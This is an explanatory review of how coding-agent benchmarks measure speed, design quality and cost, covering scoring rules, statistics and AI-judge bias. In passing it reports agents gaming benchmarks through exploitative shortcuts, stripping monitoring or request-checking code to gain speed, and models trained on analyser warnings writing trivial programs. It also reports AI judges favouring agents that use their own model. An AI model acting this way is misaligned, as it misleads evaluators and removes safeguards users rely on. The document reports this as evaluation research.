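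*GSO* (2025), which introduced the first of these benchmarks, reported a substantial gap between agents and experts. The most recent overall results come from the audit *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, which covers ten public submissions up to the end of April 2026. The audit first reran the experts' changes on four types of machine, because a change that helps on one may not help on another. 39 GSO tasks and 411 SWE-fficiency tasks stayed valid on all four under the benchmarks' own rules.

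On 384 of these 450 tasks (85.3%), at least one submission matched or beat the expert. On 449, at least one made the project faster than before. So for most of the 66 tasks where no submission matched the expert, there was a working improvement, but it was slower than the expert's.

These figures combine the best results of ten submissions, so a single agent would do worse. If ten agents each matched the expert on a random 17.5% of the tasks, at least one of them would match the expert on about 85% of the tasks (1 − 0.825¹⁰). Agents tend to succeed on many of the same tasks, so the average submission probably did better than 17.5%. In addition, 91% of the valid tasks come from SWE-fficiency, where the agents could see the workload they were scored on. Even so, the results show that agents could speed up almost all of these projects when asked to, and newer models have appeared since April.

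*Accelerate Bench* (November 2026) tests 16 agents on 32 tasks from scientific software and supercomputing competitions. The agents differed mainly in the size of their speedups.

Asking for speed can also produce misleading improvements. In *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), agents must speed up working programs that the researchers deliberately made slow. Some of the largest speedups came from shortcuts that exploited the benchmark, so the researchers check the agent's steps as well as the programs' running times. In a small trial, when they started a new session from a written summary of the first, the agent sometimes found further improvements. In those cases, the first session had ended before the agent reached the limit of its ability.

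### Correct changes that do not help

Agents have more difficulty when a slowdown comes from how several programs work together. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* with MicroPerf-Bench, a benchmark that uses microservice applications. These applications consist of many small programs, called services, that send each other requests over a network. A bank, for example, might have one service for accounts and another for transfers.

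The researchers searched more than 10,000 changes in the histories of open-source microservice projects and found only 15 that clearly fixed a performance problem and did little else. Because real examples were so scarce, they planted known design faults in seven applications to produce 65 slower versions. One fault makes a service send many small requests where one would be enough. Experts shown 12 planted faults and 12 real ones could tell them apart only 47.2% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

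The agent receives the code and a script that imitates user traffic, and has two hours to make the application faster. It may not add hardware, switch off logging or security checks, or weaken the protection of the database. Its score is the share of the lost speed that it recovers:

score = 100 × (slowed time − agent's time) ÷ (slowed time − original time)

The times are average response times under the same traffic. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 100 count as 100. A version that fails a functional test or breaks the rules also scores 0.

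In one banking application, the planted faults split money transfers across four services and raised the average response time from 9.22 to 13.81 milliseconds. An agent merged the services again, combined several database queries and reused network connections, which reduced the time to 9.04 milliseconds. The formula gives 100 × (13.81 − 9.04) ÷ (13.81 − 9.22) = 104, which is capped at 100. If the agent had only reduced the time to 11.50 milliseconds, it would have scored 50.

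Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses and ran each combination three times on all 65 versions, for a total of 1,755 runs. The average scores were:

| Model | OpenCode | OpenHands | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 40.2 | 42.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 31.8 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4 | 29.8 | 23.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second on SWE-bench Verified, which measures pass rates on bug fixes, but it recovered less than 30% of the lost speed in every harness.

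The best combination, OpenHands with GLM-5.2, averaged 42.0 points, or 42% of the lost speed. It restored full speed in 21.5% of its runs, made a partial improvement in 31.8% and scored 0 in the rest. In the runs with any improvement, it recovered an average of 79% of the lost speed (42.0 ÷ 0.533), so most of the missing points come from the runs that scored 0.

Across all combinations, 982 runs scored 0. In 48.7% of these, the agent's changes worked and followed the rules but did not make the application faster. The other runs broke a rule, failed a functional test, would not start or ran out of time. Some agents broke the rules by removing code for monitoring or checking requests, which made the application faster but took away something its users need.

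In one run on a media application, the agent merged seven requests into one, which was an improvement. It also looked at the main fault, a lock around five cache reads, but left it alone because "the 5 individual gets are cheap". A lock lets only one request through at a time. If the five reads together take 1 millisecond, a single user would never notice, but if 100 requests arrive at once, the last one waits 99 milliseconds. In the actual test, the average response time stayed at almost six seconds.

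The agent had two hours but finished in less than nine minutes. It could have run the traffic script to measure the effect of the lock, but the instructions didn't explicitly tell it to measure anything. The failure shows that the agent misjudged the cause of the slowdown, but not that it couldn't remove a lock.

### What profiling data changed

Zhang and colleagues then gave a profiling tool to one combination, Claude Code with Qwen3.7-Max. The tool runs the traffic test, measures where the application spends its time and follows individual requests from service to service.

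| | Without the tool (average of three runs) | With the tool (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 39.4 | 47.7 |
| Share of versions made faster | 45.6% | 58.5% |
| Share restored to full speed | 22.6% | 30.8% |
| Average score where the agent made any improvement | 86 | 82 |

The last row is the average score divided by the share of versions made faster. That figure did not rise, so the whole gain came from speeding up more versions, and the agent's successful repairs were about as good as before. This supports the researchers' explanation that the tool helps the agent find the slow part but does not make it a better programmer.

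In a hotel-booking application, the agent scored 0, 0 and 75.3 in three runs without the tool. In the two failed runs, it read the code and decided that the services were sending too many requests. With the tool, it compared two versions under load and measured 22.2 seconds for one and 10.8 milliseconds for the other, which showed that a shared database was the main cause. It repaired both faults in 14 minutes and scored 88.8.

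The evidence is still thin, because the researchers tried the tool in only one run. This combination scored between 37.9 and 40.2 in its three earlier runs, so a 47.7 would be unusual by chance. But another combination's scores varied by almost 12 points between identical runs. The tool also had no effect on one application, and two others scored worse with it.

Even with profiling data, the agent failed to speed up 41.5% of the versions. In a check of the planted faults, experts identified them from the running application's behaviour alone in 81.5% of cases, so the necessary information was usually there. The researchers didn't ask human developers to repair the applications under the same conditions, so we can't tell how well they would have scored.

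### Why METR's results look better

METR published much more favourable results in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. On new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check, the best public models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours.

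The results differ partly because the studies tested different models. METR evaluates the strongest public models, whereas Zhang and colleagues did not include leading models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so their best score of 42.0 is not the limit for agents in general.

A pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests that a better model can make a large difference on an optimisation task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The study covers only one task, and it measures people working with a model, so it doesn't show what either model would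 have achieved alone.

The systems differ in size too. A person or an agent can time a single script to see whether a change helped. The media application in MicroPerf-Bench has 13 services, and speeding up one may have no effect on users if they spend most of their time waiting for another. To find out, the agent has to rebuild and restart the affected services and then simulate many users at once.

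Quick feedback may matter most. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task gives the model a quick way to check its work. Models are also improving at designing tests. METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

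Agents' results also depend on how their work is scored. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. Optimisation tasks avoid this problem because running time can be measured automatically. Assessing a design usually requires someone's judgment, so METR's good results for optimisation don't show that agents would also produce good designs on request.

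None of these comparisons isolates a single cause. A direct test would run METR's strongest models on MicroPerf-Bench with and without the profiling tool. If they recovered most of the lost speed without the tool, the choice of models would explain most of the difference. If they needed the tool to do so, feedback would be the better explanation.

### Asking for clean design

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether different instructions improve the design of agents' code in SlopCodeBench, where agents extend their own programs step by step. The standard instructions only tell the agent to solve the problem and keep track of the other software it uses. The "anti-slop" version lists kinds of wasteful and overcomplicated code to avoid, and the "plan-first" version tells the agent to write a plan before coding.

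The table below gives results for three models. It uses the strict solve rate, which includes tests from earlier checkpoints. Lower is better for erosion (concentrated complexity), verbosity (duplicated or wasteful lines) and cost.

| Model | Instructions | Erosion | Verbosity | Solve rate | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 64% | 46% | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 42% | 31% | 11.2% | $0.73 |
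| | Plan-first | 55% | 40% | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 51% | 33% | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 28% | 24% | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 39% | 30% | 9.7% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 49% | 32% | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 21% | 21% | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 29% | 25% | 8.2% | $1.61 |

The anti-slop instructions reduced erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36% compared with the standard instructions. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as "up to a third", which roughly fits verbosity but is too low for erosion. A few lines of instructions could therefore prevent much of the untidiness that these agents' code had by default.

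The instructions did not stop the code from getting worse as the agents extended it. Erosion and verbosity still rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved slightly from the first checkpoint to the last when it was given the anti-slop instructions.

A lower starting point still helps a lot. For GPT-5.5, the anti-slop instructions reduced average erosion by 28 percentage points. At 1.3 points per checkpoint, losing that advantage would take about 21 more checkpoints, and the longest problem in the benchmark has eight. A project that developers keep changing for years could lose it unless someone periodically tells the agent to reorganise the code.

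The two alternatives produced cleaner code but raised costs by an average of 12.1%. GPT-5.5 solved only 18 of the 196 checkpoints with the anti-slop instructions, compared with 29 under the standard ones. For the other two models, the same instructions changed the total by at most three checkpoints, which could easily be chance. Extra rules may distract an agent from the task or lead it to remove code that looks unnecessary but handles a rare case.

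These results don't prove that the designs improved. The anti-slop instructions name the kinds of waste that count toward the verbosity score, so an agent can improve its score just by avoiding them. If the cleaner programs had also been easier to extend, the agents might have solved more of the later checkpoints, but overall solve rates did not rise. In the main experiment, erosion was also a poor predictor of success at the next checkpoint.

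### Choosing the best of several programs

A developer can also ask for several programs and keep the best one. Kadam compared this method, called best-of-n sampling, with other ways of improving code. With eight calls to a model, for example, best-of-n produces eight separate programs, and a ranking based largely on a static analyser picks one. Self-refinement would use all eight calls on one program, with the model repeatedly criticising and revising its own work.

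Equal call budgets matter because researchers compare most techniques with a single attempt, even though the techniques use more calls. A technique that uses eight calls may look good only because of the extra chances.

Kadam tested ten techniques on four models with budgets of four, eight and sixteen calls. Best-of-n matched or beat quality instructions, planning, self-refinement, a separate reviewer agent and retrieved examples in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons. These comparisons used measures that had played no part in choosing the program, such as complexity, security and the ratings of two AI judges, so the advantage did not come simply from selecting programs by the same measures later used to score them.

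In a broader comparison, Kadam tested 66 techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Compared with a single attempt, 51 of them improved the quality they were meant to improve, but only one was clearly better than best-of-n, and 22 were clearly worse. With a 95% confidence interval, about 2.5% of techniques, or one or two of the 66, would look better by chance even if all were only as good as best-of-n. The single success is therefore weak evidence that the technique is really better.

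Best-of-n selects from programs the model already writes, without training the model or asking it for better code. If a quarter of a model's programs are well written, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight will be (1 − 0.75⁸). Someone who sees only one program has a 75% chance of seeing one that isn't well written, and might conclude that the model can't write clean code.

Best-of-n depends on a reliable way of choosing among the candidates. Another technique prompted the model to fix the analyser's warnings. It left fewer warnings than best-of-n, but an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for all four models. It also reduced correctness by up to 9.94 percentage points on HumanEval+, an expanded version of the HumanEval exercises. That loss may be specific to HumanEval+, whose exercises were probably in the models' training data, because no technique had a clear effect on correctness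 in programming contests held after the models were trained.

When models wrote code in a single call, instructions to write high-quality code increased the number of maintainability warnings for every model. This seems to contradict the results from SlopCodeBench, but SlopCodeBench gave agents a list of specific faults to avoid while they built programs over many steps, and it measured different qualities. Together, the results suggest that naming the faults to avoid is more useful than a general request for quality, although no experiment has compared both kinds of instruction under the same conditions.

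Sampling also takes less computing time for a short function than for a whole application. An agent that works on a project for two hours would need 16 hours to produce eight versions, and somebody would still have to decide which one will be easiest to change.

### Does training on tests produce these defaults?

AI companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Tests are convenient for scoring code because they are automatic and fast.

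Training that rewards only passing the tests gives no advantage to the better of two programs that both pass, and it can favour a worse program that passes more often. Suppose a quick, repetitive solution passes 95% of the time and a well-organised one passes 90% of the time. The repetitive one would earn more reward on average. GPT-5.5's lower solve rate under the anti-slop instructions shows that cleaner code and passing tests can conflict.

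The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy to apply. This fits the idea that models improve most at what their training rewards. However, companies also focus on these subjects in other ways, and the analysis does not compare the speed or design of the programs that models write.

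Kadam's review discusses two ways training could make code longer than necessary. Models that learn from human preferences may get higher rewards for longer answers, and one common reinforcement learning method has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. Both findings come from studies of answer length in general, not code quality. Nobody has yet directly measured whether models that reason longer also write longer programs.

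Differences between companies' models suggest that rewards for passing tests are not the whole explanation. Under SlopCodeBench's standard instructions, average erosion fell from 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.7. If both companies used tests as rewards, something else must have caused the opposite trends, such as other rewards, different training data or the harness. In Kadam's comparison of thirteen current models, the more capable ones also wrote more maintainable code, which is hard to explain if training on tests steadily makes design worse.

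Attempts to reward code quality directly provide the clearest evidence that rewards shape it. Kadam found that models trained to produce fewer analyser warnings beat best-of-n only on the number of warnings. Some models in the reviewed studies learned to write trivial programs because these gave an analyser little to flag. Training can therefore improve the rewarded score without improving related qualities, and training on tests plausibly does the same.

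To settle the question, researchers would have to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for code that passes tests and the other for code that passes tests and runs fast. They would then compare the programs the two copies write when the prompt doesn't mention speed. The experiment would be harder for design, because researchers would first need a measure of good design that a model can't satisfy with superficial changes.

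## Does reporting each dimension change which agent looks best?

Separate results for each dimension can change which agent looks best, because agents with nearly the same pass rate can differ widely in design, speed or cost. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are an example from SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Orlanski and colleagues report these results for the two models:

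| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints solved, core tests only | 132 of 196 (67.3%) | 131 of 196 (66.8%) |
| Checkpoints solved, all current tests | 41 of 196 (20.9%) | 55 of 196 (28.1%) |
| Checkpoints solved, current and earlier tests | 19 of 196 (9.7%) | 29 of 196 (14.8%) |
| Erosion | 75% | 49% |
| Verbosity | 44% | 32% |
| Cost per checkpoint | $3.17 | $1.51 |
| Time per checkpoint | 13.1 minutes | 6.0 minutes |

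Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.5 by one checkpoint on the core tests, but GPT-5.5 does better on everything else, at half the cost. The 26-point difference in erosion (concentrated complexity) is unlikely to be chance, because its standard error is only about 4 points even if all the checkpoints of a problem count as one observation. Each model ran in its own company's harness, though, so the harness may explain part of the difference.

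Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 each solved 21 checkpoints under the strictest measure, but Kimi K2.6's erosion was 76% and GPT-5.4's was 51%. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between a high core solve rate and low erosion is only 0.10, so a developer learns almost nothing about erosion from the solve rate. It is less certain whether GPT-5.5's programs are also better designed, because erosion was a poor predictor of failure at the next checkpoint.

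A composite score can hide differences too. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 16 Java scenarios, each with a neutral and a mildly rude simulated user. Their quality index is the plain average of six scores. One is the share of runs that pass formal checks, such as tests. A language model assigns the other five, which rate the end result, obedience to instructions, avoidance of pitfalls, pleasantness and use of tools.

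Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.2 on the index in the Explyt AI Agent harness and 70.1 in Claude Code. In Claude Code, it passed the formal checks in 29 of 32 runs, compared with 26 in Explyt AI Agent, and scored 80 for its end results, compared with 66. But it scored only 58 for its use of tools, compared with 83 in Explyt AI Agent. Of all 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest formal pass rate but only the fifth-highest index. Most of the researchers work for Explyt, whose harness ranked first on the index with Claude Opus 4.7.

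Separate scores can also help explain a bad result. Kimi K2.6 came last with an index of 28.1, but this may not mean the model is weak. Of 21 reviews of its tool use, 20 found badly formatted commands, which Podivilov and colleagues traced to the online service they had used to access the model.

### Do the dimensions rise together?

Kadam found that, among thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. A general capability score is therefore a reasonable first guide for someone who wants secure or maintainable code, but a poor one for someone who needs fast programs. In PerfArena, Grok 4.6 likewise had a high pass rate but wrote slow programs.

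Kadam's finding on maintainability and the result for erosion can both be true, because his definition of maintainability covers naming, structure, complexity, style and documentation, while erosion measures only one aspect of complexity. "Design" can therefore be too broad a label for a single score.

Even when the agent that does better on one quality also does better on another, it may still not be good enough. On SusVibes, a benchmark that checks both function and security in real projects, Kadam found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

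The six scores in AgentLens also rise together, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.69 between the formal pass rate and the five ratings. Podivilov and colleagues then divided each score by the agent's index to look for differences in the agents' relative strengths. After this adjustment, the correlation between formal checks and pleasantness was −0.74, and they concluded that the scores provide largely separate information.

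This second analysis is weaker evidence than it seems. After the division, each agent's six scores always add up to the same total, so a higher score on one dimension means lower scores on others. If the six scores varied equally, their average correlation would be −0.2 even without a real trade-off, and the actual average is −0.16.

A single score therefore works well when one agent is far ahead of its rivals and the user has no special requirements. It is a poor guide for judging speed, comparing agents with similar totals, or choosing an agent for any use that requires a minimum level of security or reliability.

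### The same results under different scoring rules

Benchmarks can score speed in different ways even when they report it separately from correctness. GSO and SWE-fficiency both compare an agent's speedup of real software with an expert's. GSO reports the share of tasks on which the agent at least matches the expert. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, treating any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001.

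The two rules can score the same bad result very differently. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 497 of 498 tasks. GSO's rule gives it 99.8%, however far it fell short on the last task. SWE-fficiency's rule also counts the size of the shortfall. A failed patch counts as no change, so if the expert made the software three times as fast, the ratio of the agent's speedup to the expert's is 1/3. The task then adds 3 to the denominator instead of 1, and the score is 498 ÷ (497 + 3) = 0.996, where 1 would mean matching the expert on every task. In the worst case, with a ratio of 0.001 or less, the task adds 1,000 and the score falls to 498 ÷ (497 + 1,000) = 0.33.

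*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* compared the official rankings of eight submissions that appear on both leaderboards. It also recalculated the SWE-fficiency ranking with a minimum ratio of 0.5, so that no task adds more than twice as much to the denominator as a task on which the agent matches the expert.

| Model | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | SWE-fficiency rank with limited penalty |
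|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings of eight submissions disagree on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs, and their rank correlation is 0.452. When the researchers applied GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the correlation with GSO's official ranking rose to 0.762 and 6 pairs disagreed. Applying SWE-fficiency's rule to the GSO results instead lowered the correlation with SWE-fficiency's official ranking to 0.238, and 11 pairs disagreed.

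The agents' patches were the same throughout, so changing the scoring rule alone changed the ranking. But the two benchmarks' rankings still differed when both used the same rule. The benchmarks also contain different tasks, and SWE-fficiency's rule lets a few very bad results determine much of an agent's score. Those results can come from different agents in each benchmark.

The last column of the table isolates the penalty's effect, because it uses the same patches and tasks as the official SWE-fficiency ranking. Limiting the penalty changed six of the eight ranks. The new order disagrees with GSO's on only 3 pairs, so the size of the penalty seems to explain much of the original disagreement.

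Which rule is better depends on the user. A company that lets an agent change software without supervision may want a severe penalty for very bad results. A developer who tests every patch and discards the bad ones may care more about how often the agent matches an expert. Claude Opus 4.5 leads the official SWE-fficiency ranking, but GPT-5 beat the expert on more tasks (228 versus 212). Both users would benefit if the benchmark published each agent's number of failures, its median ratio and the number of tasks on which it beat the expert.

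### FrontierCode

Some newer benchmarks build several dimensions into their scoring. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote its tasks and the criteria for accepting a solution. As Cognition explained when it introduced the benchmark in June 2026, the criteria cover six areas:

- whether the patch solves the problem
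- whether it breaks existing behaviour
- whether it passes the project's build and style checks
- whether the agent's own tests detect the original fault
- whether the patch changes only what it needs to
- whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions

Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. A solution that meets every blocker passes, and its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. An agent's pass rate is therefore never lower than its average score.

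Blockers can concern design as well as correctness. One task requires a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, for every warning a program prints. These two simplified versions print the same text:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

The second version sends the rest of the message directly to the error output. If a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the message will be split between the file and the screen. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version and failed a blocker, although an ordinary output test would not have shown a difference.

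Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. It gives composite scores for six models on the old and new versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
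| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

The top two kept their ranks, but the gap between the best and worst of the six grew from 7.6 to 21.6 points. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to last. Cognition changed the projects, the size of the tasks and the criteria at the same time, so we can't tell from the scores which change hurt SWE-2 most.

These composite scores give little information about how often the code works. The closest comparison is an earlier result for Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set of 150 tasks, for which Cognition (2026) reported a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6%. Dividing the score by the pass rate shows that passing solutions earned an average of about 93% of the available points.

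For this model, the weighted criteria lowered the result by only 3.8 points, and the blockers accounted for the rest of the lost points. If other models' passing solutions are about as good, ranking by composite score or by pass rate will usually give the same order. The pass rate measures more than whether a patch works, because a working patch fails if it is too slow or changes too many files. To show how many patches worked, Cognition would have to publish the pass rate for each of the six areas.

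Comparing FrontierCode with an ordinary benchmark doesn't show whether reporting each dimension would change which agent looks best. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 ranks second of seven models on FrontierCode 1.1 but sixth on DeepSWE 1.1, which measures only whether patches pass tests. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the model may write unusually clean code or may just be better at FrontierCode's kind of task.

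### SWE-Atlas and Trace2Eval

SWE-Atlas also uses gates, but it separates three kinds of work: 124 tasks ask questions about a codebase, 90 require new tests and 70 require refactoring (Berndt et al.). A solution must meet every mandatory criterion and pass any automatic checks. Other criteria provide feedback without affecting acceptance. For test writing and refactoring, the benchmark also reports how often agents meet the written criteria, separately from the automatic checks. An agent whose refactored code works but is hard to maintain would therefore do worse on the criteria than on the checks.

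In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) use a weighted sum instead. They chose 129 requests from 20,000 recorded sessions in which people used coding agents, and reconstructed the files and software that each user had at the start. A language model rates the finished work from 0 to 2 on each of eleven dimensions. Accuracy counts for 50% of the total, code quality for 35% and user experience for 15%.

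In Claude Code, LongCat-2.0 and GLM-5.3 scored almost the same for code quality (90.85 and 90.70), but GLM-5.3 was 5.7 points ahead on user experience. Still, the nine models tested in Claude Code rank similarly across dimensions. Accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.97 with code quality and 0.80 with user experience. Some of this agreement may come from the judge, since a model that scores one aspect of a program highly may also score the others more generously.

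### How many tasks a subscore needs

Dividing a benchmark into dimensions leaves fewer tasks for each. Suppose five of its tasks require several modules, and an agent solves three of them. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a share, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The following table shows the interval for an agent that solves 60% of its tasks:

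| Tasks solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| 30 of 50 | 46% to 72% |
| 300 of 500 | 56% to 64% |

A rival that solves two of the five tasks has an interval from 12% to 77%, so the result is hardly any evidence that the first agent is better. Evaluators would need about 350 tasks per agent, with a separate set for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between solve rates of 60% and 70%.

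Running the same five tasks ten times shows how consistently the agent solves those five, but not how it would do on others. Repetition is still useful because agents can be inconsistent. When Podivilov and colleagues ran one configuration of GLM-5.1 five times on their 32 combinations of scenario and user, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16.

The better remedy is to include more tasks for each dimension and give both agents the same ones, so that evaluators can compare the agents task by task and remove the effect of some tasks being harder than others. This matters even for total scores. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 1.3 points on the 100 tasks of FrontierCode 1.1's main set, but each score could have a standard error of up to 5 points.

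Testing more dimensions also makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. If two agents are equally good on ten unrelated dimensions, and an evaluator tests each dimension at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that the agents will appear to differ on at least one. Evaluators can reduce this risk by naming the most important dimensions in advance or by using a stricter threshold for each.

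### Errors by AI judges

Ratings by a language model add another source of error. In ProjDevBench, for example, the model's code reviews differed from the human majority on about one in seven yes-or-no decisions.

A judge's random errors make agents look more alike. For example, a judge might approve 90% of well-designed programs and 20% of badly designed ones. If 60% of one agent's programs and 40% of another's are well designed, the judge will approve 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of the first agent's and 48% of the second's. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation to recover the real gap.

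That correction doesn't work if the judge favours particular agents. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the same work by agents that used these two models. The judges chose different winners in 36 of 157 comparisons, and in 29 of those each judge chose the agent that used its own model. Pleasantness, probably the most subjective dimension, accounted for 11 of the 29. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the bias mattered mostly in close comparisons.

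Trace2Eval could have the same problem, because its judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, belongs to the same family as two of the models it rates. Shi and colleagues found that the judge agreed with people 93.0% of the time on whether a program deserved more than zero on a dimension, about as often as people agreed with one another. On exact ratings, the judge's agreement with people matched the agreement between people only on some dimensions.

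People should therefore recheck a random sample of the judge's decisions for every agent, without knowing which agent wrote the code, to see whether the judge makes different errors for different agents. Averaging ratings from judges made by several companies would also reduce the advantage of any one model family.

### Measures that agents learn to satisfy

Once a measure is public, developers can train or instruct agents to do well on it without improving the quality it is meant to measure. In Kadam's comparison, techniques meant to improve security reduced a security detector's warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

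A higher score can still reflect real progress. Shi and colleagues turned their judge's criticisms into instructions and asked each agent to revise its work. Total scores rose by an average of 10.05 points, a larger gain than when the agents only received the original request again. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written the server side of a workflow manager but left its web page as a placeholder. After the feedback, it added working pages, forms and navigation. However, the feedback and the final score were based on the same criteria, so the average gain may overstate how much the programs improved.

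The obvious safeguard is a second measure that nobody uses for training or feedback. For example, if an agent's duplication score improves, evaluators can check whether its programs also become easier to change later. Kadam recommends independent measures for the same reason.

Cognition tries to find loopholes in a task before using it. The task's author tries to get a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution accepted, then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one to check that the criteria aren't too rigid. The company also keeps the tasks private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run scores zero if the agent consulted online sources containing the solution.

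### Weights and values

Someone has to decide how much each dimension counts, and no experiment can determine the correct weights. Berndt and colleagues point out that people with different values and goals may disagree about the same code even if they share a theory of code quality. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, the maintainer treated inconsistent use of the function as a reason to reject the patch. If it had instead been a non-blocking fault worth 10% of the points, an otherwise perfect patch would have scored 90% instead of zero.

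Trace2Eval shows when weights matter. In Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 has the highest score in all three groups, so it would come first with any weights. In the harness OpenHands, the choice is less clear:

| Model in OpenHands | Accuracy | Code quality | User experience | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.87 | 93.06 | 76.57 | 88.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.23 | 93.54 | 78.14 | 87.46 |

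Claude Fable 5 leads only on accuracy. If the three groups were weighted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol would lead by 86.6 to 86.2. Applying the official weights to these group averages also puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead, by 88.6 to 88.5, but Claude Fable 5 leads by 1.5 points in the published totals. Such a discrepancy can arise if some dimensions don't apply to every task, because averaging within each task and then across tasks gives a different result from averaging within groups.

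A benchmark should publish its component scores so that users can apply their own weights. It should also state how far its weights can change before a different agent ranks first.

### Quality scores for passing code only

Many evaluations measure speed or design only for programs that pass the tests, because the speed of an incorrect program matters little. But each agent passes a different set of tasks, and the stronger agent's set usually includes harder ones.

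In an invented example, a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. Agent A solves all the easy tasks and 40 of the hard ones, while agent B solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones. On easy tasks, 80% of each agent's programs are well designed, but on hard tasks only 50% of agent A's are.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-designed share of passing programs | 60 of 90 (67%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
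| Well-designed share on tasks both solved | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Passing and well-designed share of all tasks | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

The two agents did equally well on the tasks they both solved, and agent A produced 20 more good programs, yet the first row makes agent B look like the better designer. The second row compares design fairly, but it leaves out tasks that only one agent solved, and an agent's result changes depending on which agent it is compared with. The third row shows how often a user can expect a program that both works and is well designed. Evaluators should report the second and third rows together.

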